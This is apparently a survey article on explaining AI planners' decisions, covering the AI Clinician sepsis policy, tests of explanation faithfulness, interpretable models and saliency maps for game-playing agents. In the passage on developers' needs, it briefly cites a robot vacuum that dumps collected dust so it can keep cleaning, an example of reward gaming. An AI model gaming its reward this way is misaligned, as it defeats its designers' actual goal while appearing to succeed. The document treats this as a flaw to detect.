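# Explaining the decisions of AI agents in high-stakes settings: methods, faithfulness, and use by developers and clinicians

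## Learned planners and what it means to trace their decisions

A learned planner is an AI system that has learned, from data or reward, to choose actions for their later consequences. Examples include a program that recommends a patient's drug doses every few hours through a hospital stay, and a language model that changes a flight booking by searching, reading the result and searching again. Explanation methods aim to give people the reasons behind these systems' actions. Some methods infer the reasons by changing the inputs and observing the output. Others examine the inside of the network or have the system write out its reasons. Explanations are needed most where a wrong action can do lasting harm, as in intensive care.

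### How a learned planner chooses

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from the rewards its actions bring. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers and gives the standard definitions. At each time step, the system is in a state, a set of features such as age and blood pressure. It takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward, a number that scores the step. A policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. A trajectory is the full sequence of states, actions and outcomes in one run.

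The system learns to make its return as large as possible. The return is the sum of all rewards still to come, and later rewards usually count for less:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γrₜ₊₂ + γ²rₜ₊₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the return the system expects if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. If the Q-values are good, the system can simply take the action with the highest one. But a Q-value also depends on the policy's later choices, so a dose may score well now only because of another dose the policy would give eight hours later.

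A language-model agent fits the same scheme, with one large change to the actions it can take. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) defines the agent as a policy over its context, cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), the record of every observation and action so far. The paper adds a type of action called a thought, which is text that changes nothing in the outside world but joins the context, where it can influence later steps. The agent therefore loops through writing some reasoning, calling a tool and reading the resulting observation.

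In their question-answering tests, the tools were three commands for Wikipedia: search for a page, look up a string on it, and finish with an answer. Google's PaLM-540B model got 27.4% of one set of multi-step questions exactly right with thoughts and 25.7% without them. The gain was small, but the loop has stayed in use longer than the model. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes current agents in much the same terms.

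The two kinds of planner leave different evidence for explaining their decisions. A reinforcement-learning system often has a score for every option it rejected. A language-model agent usually has no such scores, but it leaves a long written record, any line of which may have affected what it did next.

### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's disordered response to an infection. In septic shock, its severe form, intravenous fluids alone can no longer maintain blood pressure, and the patient needs vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. More than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, an article on accountability and safety. Doctors have traditionally set a target blood pressure, given fluids until they stopped helping, and then started vasopressors. The right balance between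 fluids and vasopressors is still disputed.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, tried to learn that balance from old records. They built their system, the AI Clinician, from the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions in MIMIC-III, an open database from a Boston teaching hospital. For each patient they took 48 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results and treatment already given, over up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. They divided this record into 4-hour steps, and a clustering algorithm sorted the steps into 750 groups of similar patient conditions, which are the states. Two further states, discharge and death, mark the end of a trajectory.

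Each of the two drugs has five levels, zero and four ranges taken from what doctors had given, so the actions form a grid of 25 combinations.

| Level | Intravenous fluid (mL per 4 hours) | Vasopressor, highest rate (µg per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | over 530 | over 0.45 |

The only reward comes at the end, and it is +100 if the patient is alive at 90 days and −100 if not. (For tests on a second database, which had no 90-day records, the researchers used death in hospital.) Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) defended using only a final reward in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply to critics, arguing that treatment aimed at short-term numbers such as blood pressure can worsen long-term survival. This reward also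 makes the Q-value easy to interpret. Ignoring the discount, a Q-value of 60 means an expected survival chance of 80%, because 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. The discount is mild, since with γ at 0.99 a reward of 100 at the eighteenth step, 72 hours on, still counts for about 84.

To compute the policy, the researchers first counted how often each state followed each combination of state and dose, and dropped combinations with fewer than five cases. The counts gave them T(s′, s, a), the estimated probability that a patient in state s who receives dose a moves to state s′. They then used policy iteration. The procedure starts from a random policy and works out V(s), the return to expect from each state under it. Next it scores every available dose in every state:

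Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′, s, a) × [R(s′) + γV(s′)], with the sum running over all next states s′.

The algorithm then assigns each state its highest-scoring dose and repeats the cycle until no state's dose changes. The group did this for 500 clusterings of the data and kept the policy with the best worst-case estimate on patients held back from training.

On past records from 128 other American hospitals, the estimated value of this policy was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' decisions. The policy would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% under the doctors. No patient in the study received a dose on the system's advice, and Komorowski and colleagues called the system a proof of concept, nowhere near ready as a medical device. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, still finds many policies across the field scored on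 old data and little evidence from actual care.

The finished policy is a table of 750 rows, each containing one pair of doses. It has no neural network, and anyone with the file can look up what it recommends, but the table does not include the reasons for its recommendations. A planner can therefore be hard to explain even without a large network that people cannot read.

### Why one step in a sequence is hard to explain

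A system that makes a single prediction computes y = f(x), so its answer depends only on the input x and the function f. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) uses a small grid game to show how much more can be involved in a sequence of decisions. The agent must pick up a key and carry it to the lock of the same colour, and some squares are ice, which brings a small risk of a large penalty. The agent might move right because it picked up the blue key earlier, because the blue lock is in that direction, and because its policy favours a fast route over ice to a slow, safe one. A picture of which squares influenced the move would not show any of these reasons.

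In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained a neural-network policy on a simulated benchmark built with the AI Clinician's data processing. The policy reached a survival probability of 0.8751, the highest that any policy can reach in that simulation. Gross then shuffled the input features one at a time to see which of them changed the chosen dose. In 93.4% of states, the most important feature was the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours, a reliance that the survival score had not revealed. Gross suspects that the policy learned to continue or adjust the last dose, with little regard for how the patient's organs were doing. The network may instead simply use the last dose to tell patient states apart, since the benchmark has only 716 of them.

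Reasons that concern future outcomes are harder to recover, because the Q-value combines those outcomes into one number. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) points out that this hides when each outcome is expected. Two doses can have the same Q-value even though one leads to an uneventful first day and the other to an early crisis. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021) argues that to explain an action by its purpose, a system has to forecast both its own later behaviour and its environment's response. Even if the forecast is wrong, the stated purpose may be the real reason for the action.

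One case from a replication of the AI Clinician illustrates these difficulties together. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) describes a state in which almost every measurement was normal apart from a slightly raised white blood cell count. Doctors most often gave patients in this state 30 mL of fluid, barely enough to keep the intravenous line open, and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 mL and a vasopressor. One of the patients was a woman recovering well from heart bypass surgery, whose scans had shown signs of fluid on the lungs. More fluid would probably have raised her risk.

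The policy chose the treatment because it compared well with the rejected alternative in the training data, though nothing in her condition called for it. Of the 632 times the state occurred in that data, doctors had chosen the aggressive dose 6 times, and all 6 patients lived. They had chosen the usual dose 161 times, and 13 of those patients died. Six out of six is a higher survival rate than 148 out of 161, so the policy preferred the rare dose. But if the dose made no difference, all six patients would still survive about 60% of the time. The model's forecast was no better founded. In two of five simulated continuations, the woman left intensive care within four hours of receiving the vasopressor, which no doctor would expect. An explanation that pointed to her white cell count would have shown none of this.

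Komorowski and colleagues had already said in their 2019 reply that the system chooses only among doses doctors gave fairly often. They reported that doctors had used the recommended dose more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237 states it was rarer, and six cases were enough for a dose to pass the five-case minimum.

### Who asks for reasons, and which ones

"Why did the agent do that?" can mean several things. Saulières sorts explanation methods by whether they explain a whole policy, one sequence of events or a single action, but people's questions are more specific than these categories.

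| Question | About a sepsis policy | About a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Which input mattered? | Did the blood pressure or the last fluid dose drive this advice? | Which line of the search result led to this tool call? |
| Why not another action? | Why a vasopressor and not more fluid? | Why search again when it could have answered? |
| What is the plan? | When does the policy expect to stop the drug? | What will it do once it has cancelled the booking? |
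| Where did the run go wrong? | At which 4-hour step did the dosing leave a sensible course? | Which early mistake did the later steps build on? |

Answering one of these questions rarely answers another. For instance, a ranking of inputs cannot show where a run failed, because finding the failure requires the record of the whole run. Yao and colleagues examined such records by hand for a sample of their agent's answers that had been marked wrong. They attributed 47% to faulty reasoning, including loops in which the model repeated itself, and 23% to searches that returned nothing useful. In another 29%, the answer was right but did not match the official wording.

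Developers ask for explanations before release, mostly to find out whether a model scores well for the wrong reasons. Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, describe a model that identified high-risk patients from X-rays very well at Mount Sinai hospital but performed worse elsewhere, because it had learned to recognise the X-ray machine used for the hospital's intensive-care patients. With planners, developers also have to look for flaws in the reward. Gajcin and Dusparic give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that throws out the dust it has collected so that it can keep cleaning.

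Clinicians at the bedside are deciding about one patient and have little time. Amann and colleagues distinguish explanations of how a system works in general from explanations of which features counted in a particular case, and they think riskier uses will regularly need the second kind. The AI Clinician came with only the first kind, a ranking of the variables that best predicted when it would recommend each drug. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that this ranking does not make the advice interpretable for an individual patient.

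After harm has occurred, investigators try to establish who or what failed, and the clinician's conduct is part of the evidence. A court may want to know whether the doctor followed the system's advice or overruled it, and Amann and colleagues found no settled law on how much that matters. Zhao recommends that evaluations record how the system presented its advice, how a clinician could override it and how long the response took. An inquiry would need the same details, and nobody can reconstruct them later if the system did not log them.

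All these requests are made in the hope that a person who sees the reasons for a bad decision will recognise it as bad and stop it. Amann and colleagues expect clinicians to be able to check single predictions for patterns that suggest an error. Yao and colleagues expected people to inspect an agent's written thoughts and correct its course by editing them. The case of the bypass patient shows why this hope is reasonable. Few doctors would give 848 mL of fluid after learning that the advice was based on six earlier patients and a discharge within four hours.

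Ji and colleagues needed the training counts, the simulated futures and the patient's full notes to find those reasons. A shorter explanation would have helped only if it were faithful, meaning that it matched the computation behind the dose. Zhao warns that a plausible account after the fact is no evidence of that. The doctor would then have to check the explanation against the patient's condition, despite automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without looking for evidence against it. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* is among the studies that have since tested how doctors prescribe when they see the AI Clinician's doses, with and without reasons.

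## What makes an explanation faithful, and how that is tested

A doctor who reads that a system advised a vasopressor "because lactate is high" can judge whether high lactate is a good reason to give the drug. Whether it was the system's reason is a separate question. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who receives a prediction that someone will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning.

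Reading an explanation more closely does not help a doctor judge whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to check its explanation would not need one. A doctor can only compare the explanation with medical knowledge, which measures plausibility. This comparison can mislead, because a faithful explanation of why the model recommended a bad dose should look wrong to the doctor.

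An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better at their task by trusting the answers with sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached those answers.

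In an invented example, a hospital uses a dosing model on two wards, A and B, with half the patients on each. The model gives every patient on ward A a score of 0.90 for needing a vasopressor and every patient on ward B a score of 0.20, and it recommends the drug above 0.5. It ignores lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood in severe sepsis. But sicker patients tend to go to ward A, so lactate is high in 80% of the patients there and in only 20% of those on ward B. For a patient on ward A with a lactate of 5.2 mmol/L, well above normal, the system recommends the drug and gives "high lactate" as the explanation, which most doctors would accept.

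### Deleting the cited inputs

If an input drove the decision, removing it should change the output. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into two widely used scores for text classifiers. The explanation r is the set of words that supposedly mattered, and m(x)ⱼ is the probability the model gives to its predicted class j on the full input x.

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x \ r)ⱼ

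sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

Here x \ r is the input without the cited words, and m(r)ⱼ is the probability when the model sees only the cited words. High comprehensiveness means that the model relied on those words, and a negative value means that it became more confident without them. Low sufficiency, by contrast, means that the cited words were enough to support the output. When an explanation scores every word, DeYoung and colleagues take the top-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results.

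Words can be deleted from a text, but a patient is always on some ward, so the tester has to choose what replaces a deleted ward code. The simplest choice is to average the scores for both wards. With lactate deleted, the patient's score stays at 0.90, so "high lactate" has a comprehensiveness of 0. With only lactate kept, the score is 0.55, the average of 0.90 and 0.20, so sufficiency is 0.35. An explanation that cited the ward would have a comprehensiveness of 0.35 and a sufficiency of 0, so the test identifies "high lactate" as the false explanation.

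Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, instead estimated the missing value from the other columns of a census record. In the invented hospital, the same method estimates the missing ward from the patient's lactate. Of the patients with high lactate, 80% are on ward A, so their average score is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.76. The sufficiency of "high lactate" improves from 0.35 to 0.14, and the comprehensiveness of the ward falls to 0.14. The model has not changed, but the false explanation looks much better because lactate now stands in for the missing ward code.

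### Randomising the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that doesn't require deleting inputs. The test replaces a trained network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, with random ones and produces the explanation again. One version randomizes the layers cumulatively, from the output down to the input, and another randomizes only one layer. The old and new explanations are then compared, for instance by checking whether they rank the inputs in the same order. If an explanation stays the same after all the weights are randomized, it cannot be describing what the model learned.

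In a companion test, the researchers shuffle the training labels and train a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network can only guess on new cases. If an explanation method gives the same explanations for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, it does not capture the relationship between inputs and labels. Several popular kinds of saliency map failed these tests even though they looked convincing.

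Whether the dosing model's explanation passes the test depends on how the explanation was produced. Suppose a text generator trained on doctors' notes writes "high lactate" whenever lactate is above 4. After the reset, every patient's score is close to 0.5 but the text is unchanged, so the explanation fails. Suppose instead that software produces the explanation by comparing average scores. Patients with high lactate average 0.76 and the rest average 0.34, a gap of 0.42, so the software reports that lactate matters. After the reset, the gap shrinks to almost nothing and the explanation changes, so it passes even though it was just as false as before.

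Failing the test is therefore much more informative than passing it. But even a failure can depend on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed this with new image tasks on which a method that had failed the original test passed.

### Predicting the model's behaviour

A person who has learned how a model decides should be able to predict its outputs. Simulation tests measure this ability. In a forward test, people study cases with explanations, then predict the model's output on new cases. In a counterfactual test, they see one case with its output and explanation, then predict the output for an altered version of that case.

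Hase and Bansal ran both kinds of test with 32 undergraduates, using five explanation methods on film reviews and census records. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output on new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted again, so any improvement could be attributed to the explanations. Participants never saw explanations for the test cases, because many explanations give away the model's output. The model got half the test cases wrong, so participants could not succeed by giving the true answer.

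Few of the methods clearly helped. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around a single case, raised accuracy on the census records by about 11 percentage points. Showing participants similar past cases raised counterfactual accuracy by about 10 points. These were the only statistically significant results among twenty comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one significant result. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped them.

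Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, put the improvement on a common scale by dividing it by the largest improvement possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A gain of 1 means readers with the explanation predict perfectly, a gain of 0 means the explanation did not help, and a negative gain means it misled them.

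The invented model recommends the drug to half the patients, so a reader who guesses is right 50% of the time. A reader who believes the lactate explanation expects the drug for every patient with high lactate, and is right 80% of the time. The gain is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, a high score for a false explanation. The gain depends on which new cases the testers choose. If they choose patients whose ward and lactate are unrelated, accuracy drops to 50% and the gain to zero. If every new case is a patient from the examples moved to the other ward, the reader expects each patient's advice to stay the same and is always wrong, so the gain is −1.

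Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found the same sensitivity when they varied how they altered the questions. When language models did the predicting, explanations raised accuracy by about 0.30 for a weaker model but 0.15 for a stronger one, which could already predict many answers without them.

Using language models as predictors makes these tests inexpensive, but the predictors can score well without an explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave such predictors only the task description and the names of the possible answers. On several datasets, the predictors still matched the tested model's answers more than 70% of the time, even though the model had been wrong on half the cases, because they were mostly solving the task themselves. When the group replaced the answer names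 with labels such as "Class 1", a dummy explanation that only revealed which label stood for which answer beat every real explanation method they tried.

### Changing the supposed cause

The most direct test is an intervention, in which researchers change the supposed cause, keep everything else the same and run the model again. Mayne and colleagues give the example of a language model that assesses two patients for heart disease. The patients' records differ only in age, and the model gives different answers, so a faithful explanation should mention age. Researchers can intervene in the same way on an activation inside a network or a line of written reasoning.

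For the patient on ward A, lowering lactate from 5.2 to 1.0 leaves the score at 0.90, so lactate had no effect. Moving the patient to ward B, with lactate still at 5.2, lowers the score to 0.20, an effect of 0.70. This is twice the 0.35 from the deletion test, because this test compares the ward A score with the ward B score instead of the average of the two.

| Test | "High lactate" | "Ward A" |
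|---|---|---|
| Delete, fill with overall average | comprehensiveness 0, sufficiency 0.35 | comprehensiveness 0.35, sufficiency 0 |
| Delete, fill from the patient's other data | comprehensiveness 0, sufficiency 0.14 | comprehensiveness 0.14, sufficiency 0 |
| Randomise the weights | gap in average scores falls from 0.42 to about 0 | gap falls from 0.70 to about 0 |
| Predict new patients from the same hospital | 80% right | 100% right |
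| Predict patients whose ward and lactate are unrelated | 50% right | 100% right |
| Change the cited input | score stays at 0.90 | score falls from 0.90 to 0.20 |

Changing one input at a time can miss inputs whose effects depend on each other. If a model recommended the drug to anyone who was on ward A or had high lactate, altering either one alone would not change the recommendation for a patient with both, so each would look irrelevant. Jacovi and Goldberg note that deletion tests assume inputs contribute independently, and that this assumption has drawn justified criticism.

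Edits can also produce records of patients who could not exist. When Mayne and colleagues applied an earlier editing method to breast cancer records, some of the edited records made no medical sense. They therefore compared pairs of real records that differed in one or two features. This keeps the cases realistic, but the tester can only test differences that occur in the data.

### What limits the tests

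Explanations of the dosing model were easy to judge because its rule was known. For a real network, nobody has the correct explanation to compare against. Researchers can get around this by training a network to rely on a feature they choose. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* trained networks on images containing two objects so that only one object determined the label, and the researchers therefore knew which object a saliency map should highlight. But a method that passes this kind of test may still fail to identify the features a hospital's model has learned on its own.

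Deletion can also produce inputs unlike any the model has seen, so a drop in its score may be due to the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of the deleted words. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) deliberately exploited this weakness by using a detector to identify inputs with parts removed. On questions about clinical trial reports, comprehensiveness rose from 0.13 to 0.61, while task accuracy stayed the same. A developer could therefore get a good faithfulness score without making any explanation more faithful. Some researchers retrain the model after each deletion so that the reduced inputs become familiar. In the invented hospital, though, a model retrained without the ward code would probably learn to use lactate, and the test would then be measuring a different model.

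Every explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that any method's explanations will fail to match the model's reasoning on some inputs, and that proving this again for each new method achieves little. They prefer to measure faithfulness by degree and ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or group of similar cases.

### Whether the scores agree

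Grading requires a scale, and the available scales often conflict. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure called infidelity can each rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity applies to explanations that give every input a numerical score. It measures how well those scores, φ, predict the change in the model's output s when the tester shifts the inputs by a random amount I:

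infidelity = E[(φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))²]

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can conflict, as a small change to the dosing model shows. Suppose the score is 0.90 for patients on ward A with low blood pressure, 0.60 for anyone else with high lactate, and 0.20 for everybody else. A patient has all three features, and the tester treats a deleted feature as absent. Deleting the ward lowers the score by 0.30, to 0.60, and deleting lactate leaves it unchanged, so the ward does better on comprehensiveness. Keeping only the ward lowers the score by 0.70, to 0.20, and keeping only lactate lowers it by 0.30, to 0.60. A smaller drop is better for sufficiency, so lactate does better on that measure. Both results are correct, because this patient's score would have been lower without the ward, and lactate alone supports a recommendation better than the ward alone does.

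Such conflicts are common in practice. *DocXEval* (2026) compared how different faithfulness measures ranked explanation methods for models that read documents. One measure correlated moderately with several others, at about 0.5 to 0.65, while two had no correlation with the rest. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites work in which the explanations that needed the fewest deletions to flip a decision could have the worst sufficiency. For written explanations, *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) found that two measures gave opposite results on 48% of the questions in one dataset, averaged over four models, which is close to the 50% expected if both results were coin tosses.

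Shanklin and colleagues argue that these measures mostly test different claims. The explanation "high lactate" could mean that the dose would have been different without it, that high lactate alone was enough, or that lactate counted for more than anything else. Nobody can judge whether the explanation is accurate without knowing which of these it means. The setting sometimes helps determine this. American lenders who refuse credit must state their principal reasons, and official guidance requires these to describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. A hospital buying a dosing system could likewise decide which claim its doctors will rely on and ask for the test that fits, since a faithfulness score is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know which claim was tested.

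### Interpretable models instead of explanations

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that better tests would not solve the problem, because an explanation is a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If it were completely faithful, it would equal the original, and nobody would need the original. Otherwise it is wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, a user who cannot tell which 10% of explanations are wrong cannot trust any of them. An explanation can also give the right answers for the wrong reasons, as the lactate explanation does. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists imitated it with a linear model that used race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS may have depended only on age and criminal history, which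 are correlated with race.

Rudin recommends models that people can follow directly, such as short lists of rules or points systems. She calls it a myth that these must be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. In data from one Florida county, a list of three rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs as well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the proposal so that the deployer has to prove that no such model exists.

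Jacovi and Goldberg reply that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs testing. Researchers once treated attention weights, which show how strongly a network weighs each word, as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on their faithfulness. Even a simple model may be hard for people to follow. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could alter examples and watch a model's predictions change, yet explanations did not help them predict its output, even when the model was linear.

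Rudin's claim that every explanation must be wrong also assumes that an explanation has to reproduce the whole model. "This patient would have had the same advice with normal lactate" is a much narrower statement, and it can be exactly true. Her worry about trust remains, because a doctor cannot know whether such a statement is true unless somebody has tested it.

Anyone can read the AI Clinician's table, but the reason for the bypass patient's fluid dose was in the training data. Rudin would probably not consider a 750-row table interpretable, since she values models small enough to take in at once. A shorter set of dosing rules might have made the unusual recommendation easier to spot, but the reasons for it would still have been in the data. No short list of rules can yet replace language-model agents, which work from free text.

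### Validation instead of explanations

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, also distrust explanations of single decisions, but they want developers to focus on thorough validation across many different populations, to show that patients do better. As Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) summarise their view in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, explanation methods can be useful for understanding a system in general, but users too often cannot tell whether an explanation for an individual patient makes sense and fall back on intuition. Others add that medicine already relies on effective drugs whose mechanism nobody knows.

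The invented hospital supports part of this argument. Suppose high lactate is the right reason to give the drug. The ward-based model then makes the right choice for 80% of patients at the hospital where it was built. At another hospital, where ward and lactate are unrelated, it is right for only 50%, so people can see that something is wrong without an explanation. A doctor at the first hospital who reads the explanation "high lactate" would not notice the problem.

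But the drop does not show what to repair, whereas switching the ward code finds the fault in one run, before a second hospital has used the model on any patients. Cinà and colleagues similarly argue that explanations can help developers discard implausible models before a trial. They call the choice between validation and explanation a false one, because trials are slow and expensive and often don't represent ordinary patients. On single cases, they answer that the criticism applies mainly to images, where the doctor may interpret a highlighted patch differently from how the model used it. A glucose reading in a patient record has a clear meaning, so a doctor can judge whether it is a sensible reason. That helps the doctor assess plausibility, but a reason with a clear meaning can still be false, as "high lactate" was.

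Validation has to include the people who use the system. A randomised trial in Copenhagen revealed a problem that testing the model alone would have missed. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes the model, which listened to emergency calls and recognised more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did, and faster. But dispatchers who received its alerts during live calls did not identify significantly more arrests than those working without it. The alerts came with no reasons, which may be why staff tended to disregard them. No study has tested this, and the false alarms may have mattered as much.

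Reviews of whether clinical AI must be explainable find the question unresolved. Of the 44 publications in *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, 27 argue that clinical AI can be ethically acceptable without explanations, some only in certain contexts, and 17 argue that it cannot. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* covers 34 publications over six years and finds neither a consensus nor a trend. Hildt attributes the disagreement to a shortage of empirical data. The AI Clinician, which recommends doses for sepsis, has not met the standard implied by Ghassemi and colleagues' position, because its main evidence is an estimate from old records. Until there are trials, checking its reasons is one of the few ways to catch a dangerous recommendation before it is used to treat a patient.

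## Explanations computed from inputs, values and training cases

A doctor or developer can learn a lot about a planner's decision without interpreting its network's internals. They can change the inputs and see how the output changes, compare the scores of alternative actions, simulate a different dose, or find the past patients whose data an estimate depends on.

| Method | What goes in | Calculation | What comes out |
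|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation saliency | One image or record | Change in output when each part is blurred or masked | A map of the influential parts |
| Shapley attribution | One record and a rule for missing values | Average effect of adding each input to the others | A share of the output for each input |
| Q-value gap | The Q-values of all actions in one state | Differences between them | The margin by which the chosen action won |
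| Changed dose | A state, another dose and a model of patients | Simulated continuations | A predicted course under each dose |
| Influential cases | The recorded cases | Change in the estimate when one case is removed | The past cases that matter most |
| Counterfactual | One state and another action | Search for the smallest change that leads to that action | An altered state |

### Saliency maps

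Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made saliency maps for agents that play old video games from the screen image. Their network gives every joystick move a score. To find out how much one spot on the screen matters, the method blurs the image around it, runs the network again and measures how far the scores have moved:

S(i, j) = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

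Here π(I) is the list of move scores for the original frame and π(I′) is the list for the frame blurred around the point (i, j). The researchers used a blur because a grey patch would add its own edges and colours, whereas blurring the ball only makes its position less certain. They repeated the calculation at every fifth pixel in each direction and overlaid the results on the frame as colour. The same calculation on the network's value estimate, which is its forecast of future reward, gives a separate map of what affects that estimate.

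In Pong, the agent often won with a shot that its opponent could not return. The maps showed that just before this shot, little besides the agent's own paddle mattered, not even the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent was exploiting a predictable game with a fixed series of moves. From watching it play, they had assumed that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. An agent that remembered where the ball was heading could also produce the same map, because the method blurs only the current frame and this network had a memory of earlier ones.

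### Testing what the maps seem to show

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that 11 of 90 papers used saliency maps to make claims about an agent, with 46 claims in total. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. In one of those three, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet beside the route. The agent left the pellet and repeated its usual moves. Other claims were impossible to test, such as the statement that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

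To make such claims testable, Atrey and colleagues rewrote them in a fixed form: an object is salient, so the agent has learned to recognise something, and this results in a certain behaviour. They then changed the game itself, using a version of the Atari games in which a researcher can set the position of every object. Moving the bricks produces an ordinary game position, whereas blurring a frame produces an image that could never occur in the game. If the agent had learned the concept in the claim, the saliency should follow the object when it moves. They trained agents with one common algorithm and tested three claims, each with three kinds of saliency map.

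The best-known claim concerned Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall, and the saliency map highlights the tunnel, so observers concluded that the agents aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues shifted the whole wall sideways with the tunnel intact. Saliency on the tunnel depended on its position, weakening when the tunnel moved left and strengthening when it moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern.

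In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to track its position in a memorised route. The researchers reset the score at intervals, randomised it, froze it or made it count down from 3,000. The agent played worse, to different degrees, usually because it died early. But the saliency of the score hardly changed, and changes in reward correlated only weakly with changes in saliency (−0.10 to 0.29 across the three kinds of saliency map).

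The remaining claim was that the Amidar agent watches nearby enemies to avoid them. Over 1,000 frames, the maps made by masking whole objects showed no consistent relation between an enemy's distance and its saliency. The blur-based maps showed a weak relation in the expected direction, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, these correlations weakened to between −0.13 and 0.13.

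The experiments did not support any of the three claims as stated, though they supported part of the Amidar claim. The agent's play depended on the displayed score, as the saliency map had suggested, but the map could not show how. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for finding hypotheses but cannot confirm them. They did not retest the 46 published claims, so their experiments do not refute them. The Breakout result also does not show that the agent ignored tunnels, since it may have learned to aim at tunnels on one side only.

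Narrower claims based on saliency have held up better. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added up the saliency of the pixels in each object and averaged it over 50 game images. In Breakout, the bricks received about 60% of the total in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, and about 20% in agents trained with A2C and PPO. The QR-DQN agents scored about as well as the A2C and PPO agents, so the score alone would not have revealed the difference. They then changed the colour of the bricks. The agents with high brick saliency lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while the others played about as well as before. Recolouring the score display and the wall above had no measurable effect on any of the agents. This supports the claim that some agents relied on how the bricks looked, which is a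 much narrower claim than one about what the agents were aiming at.

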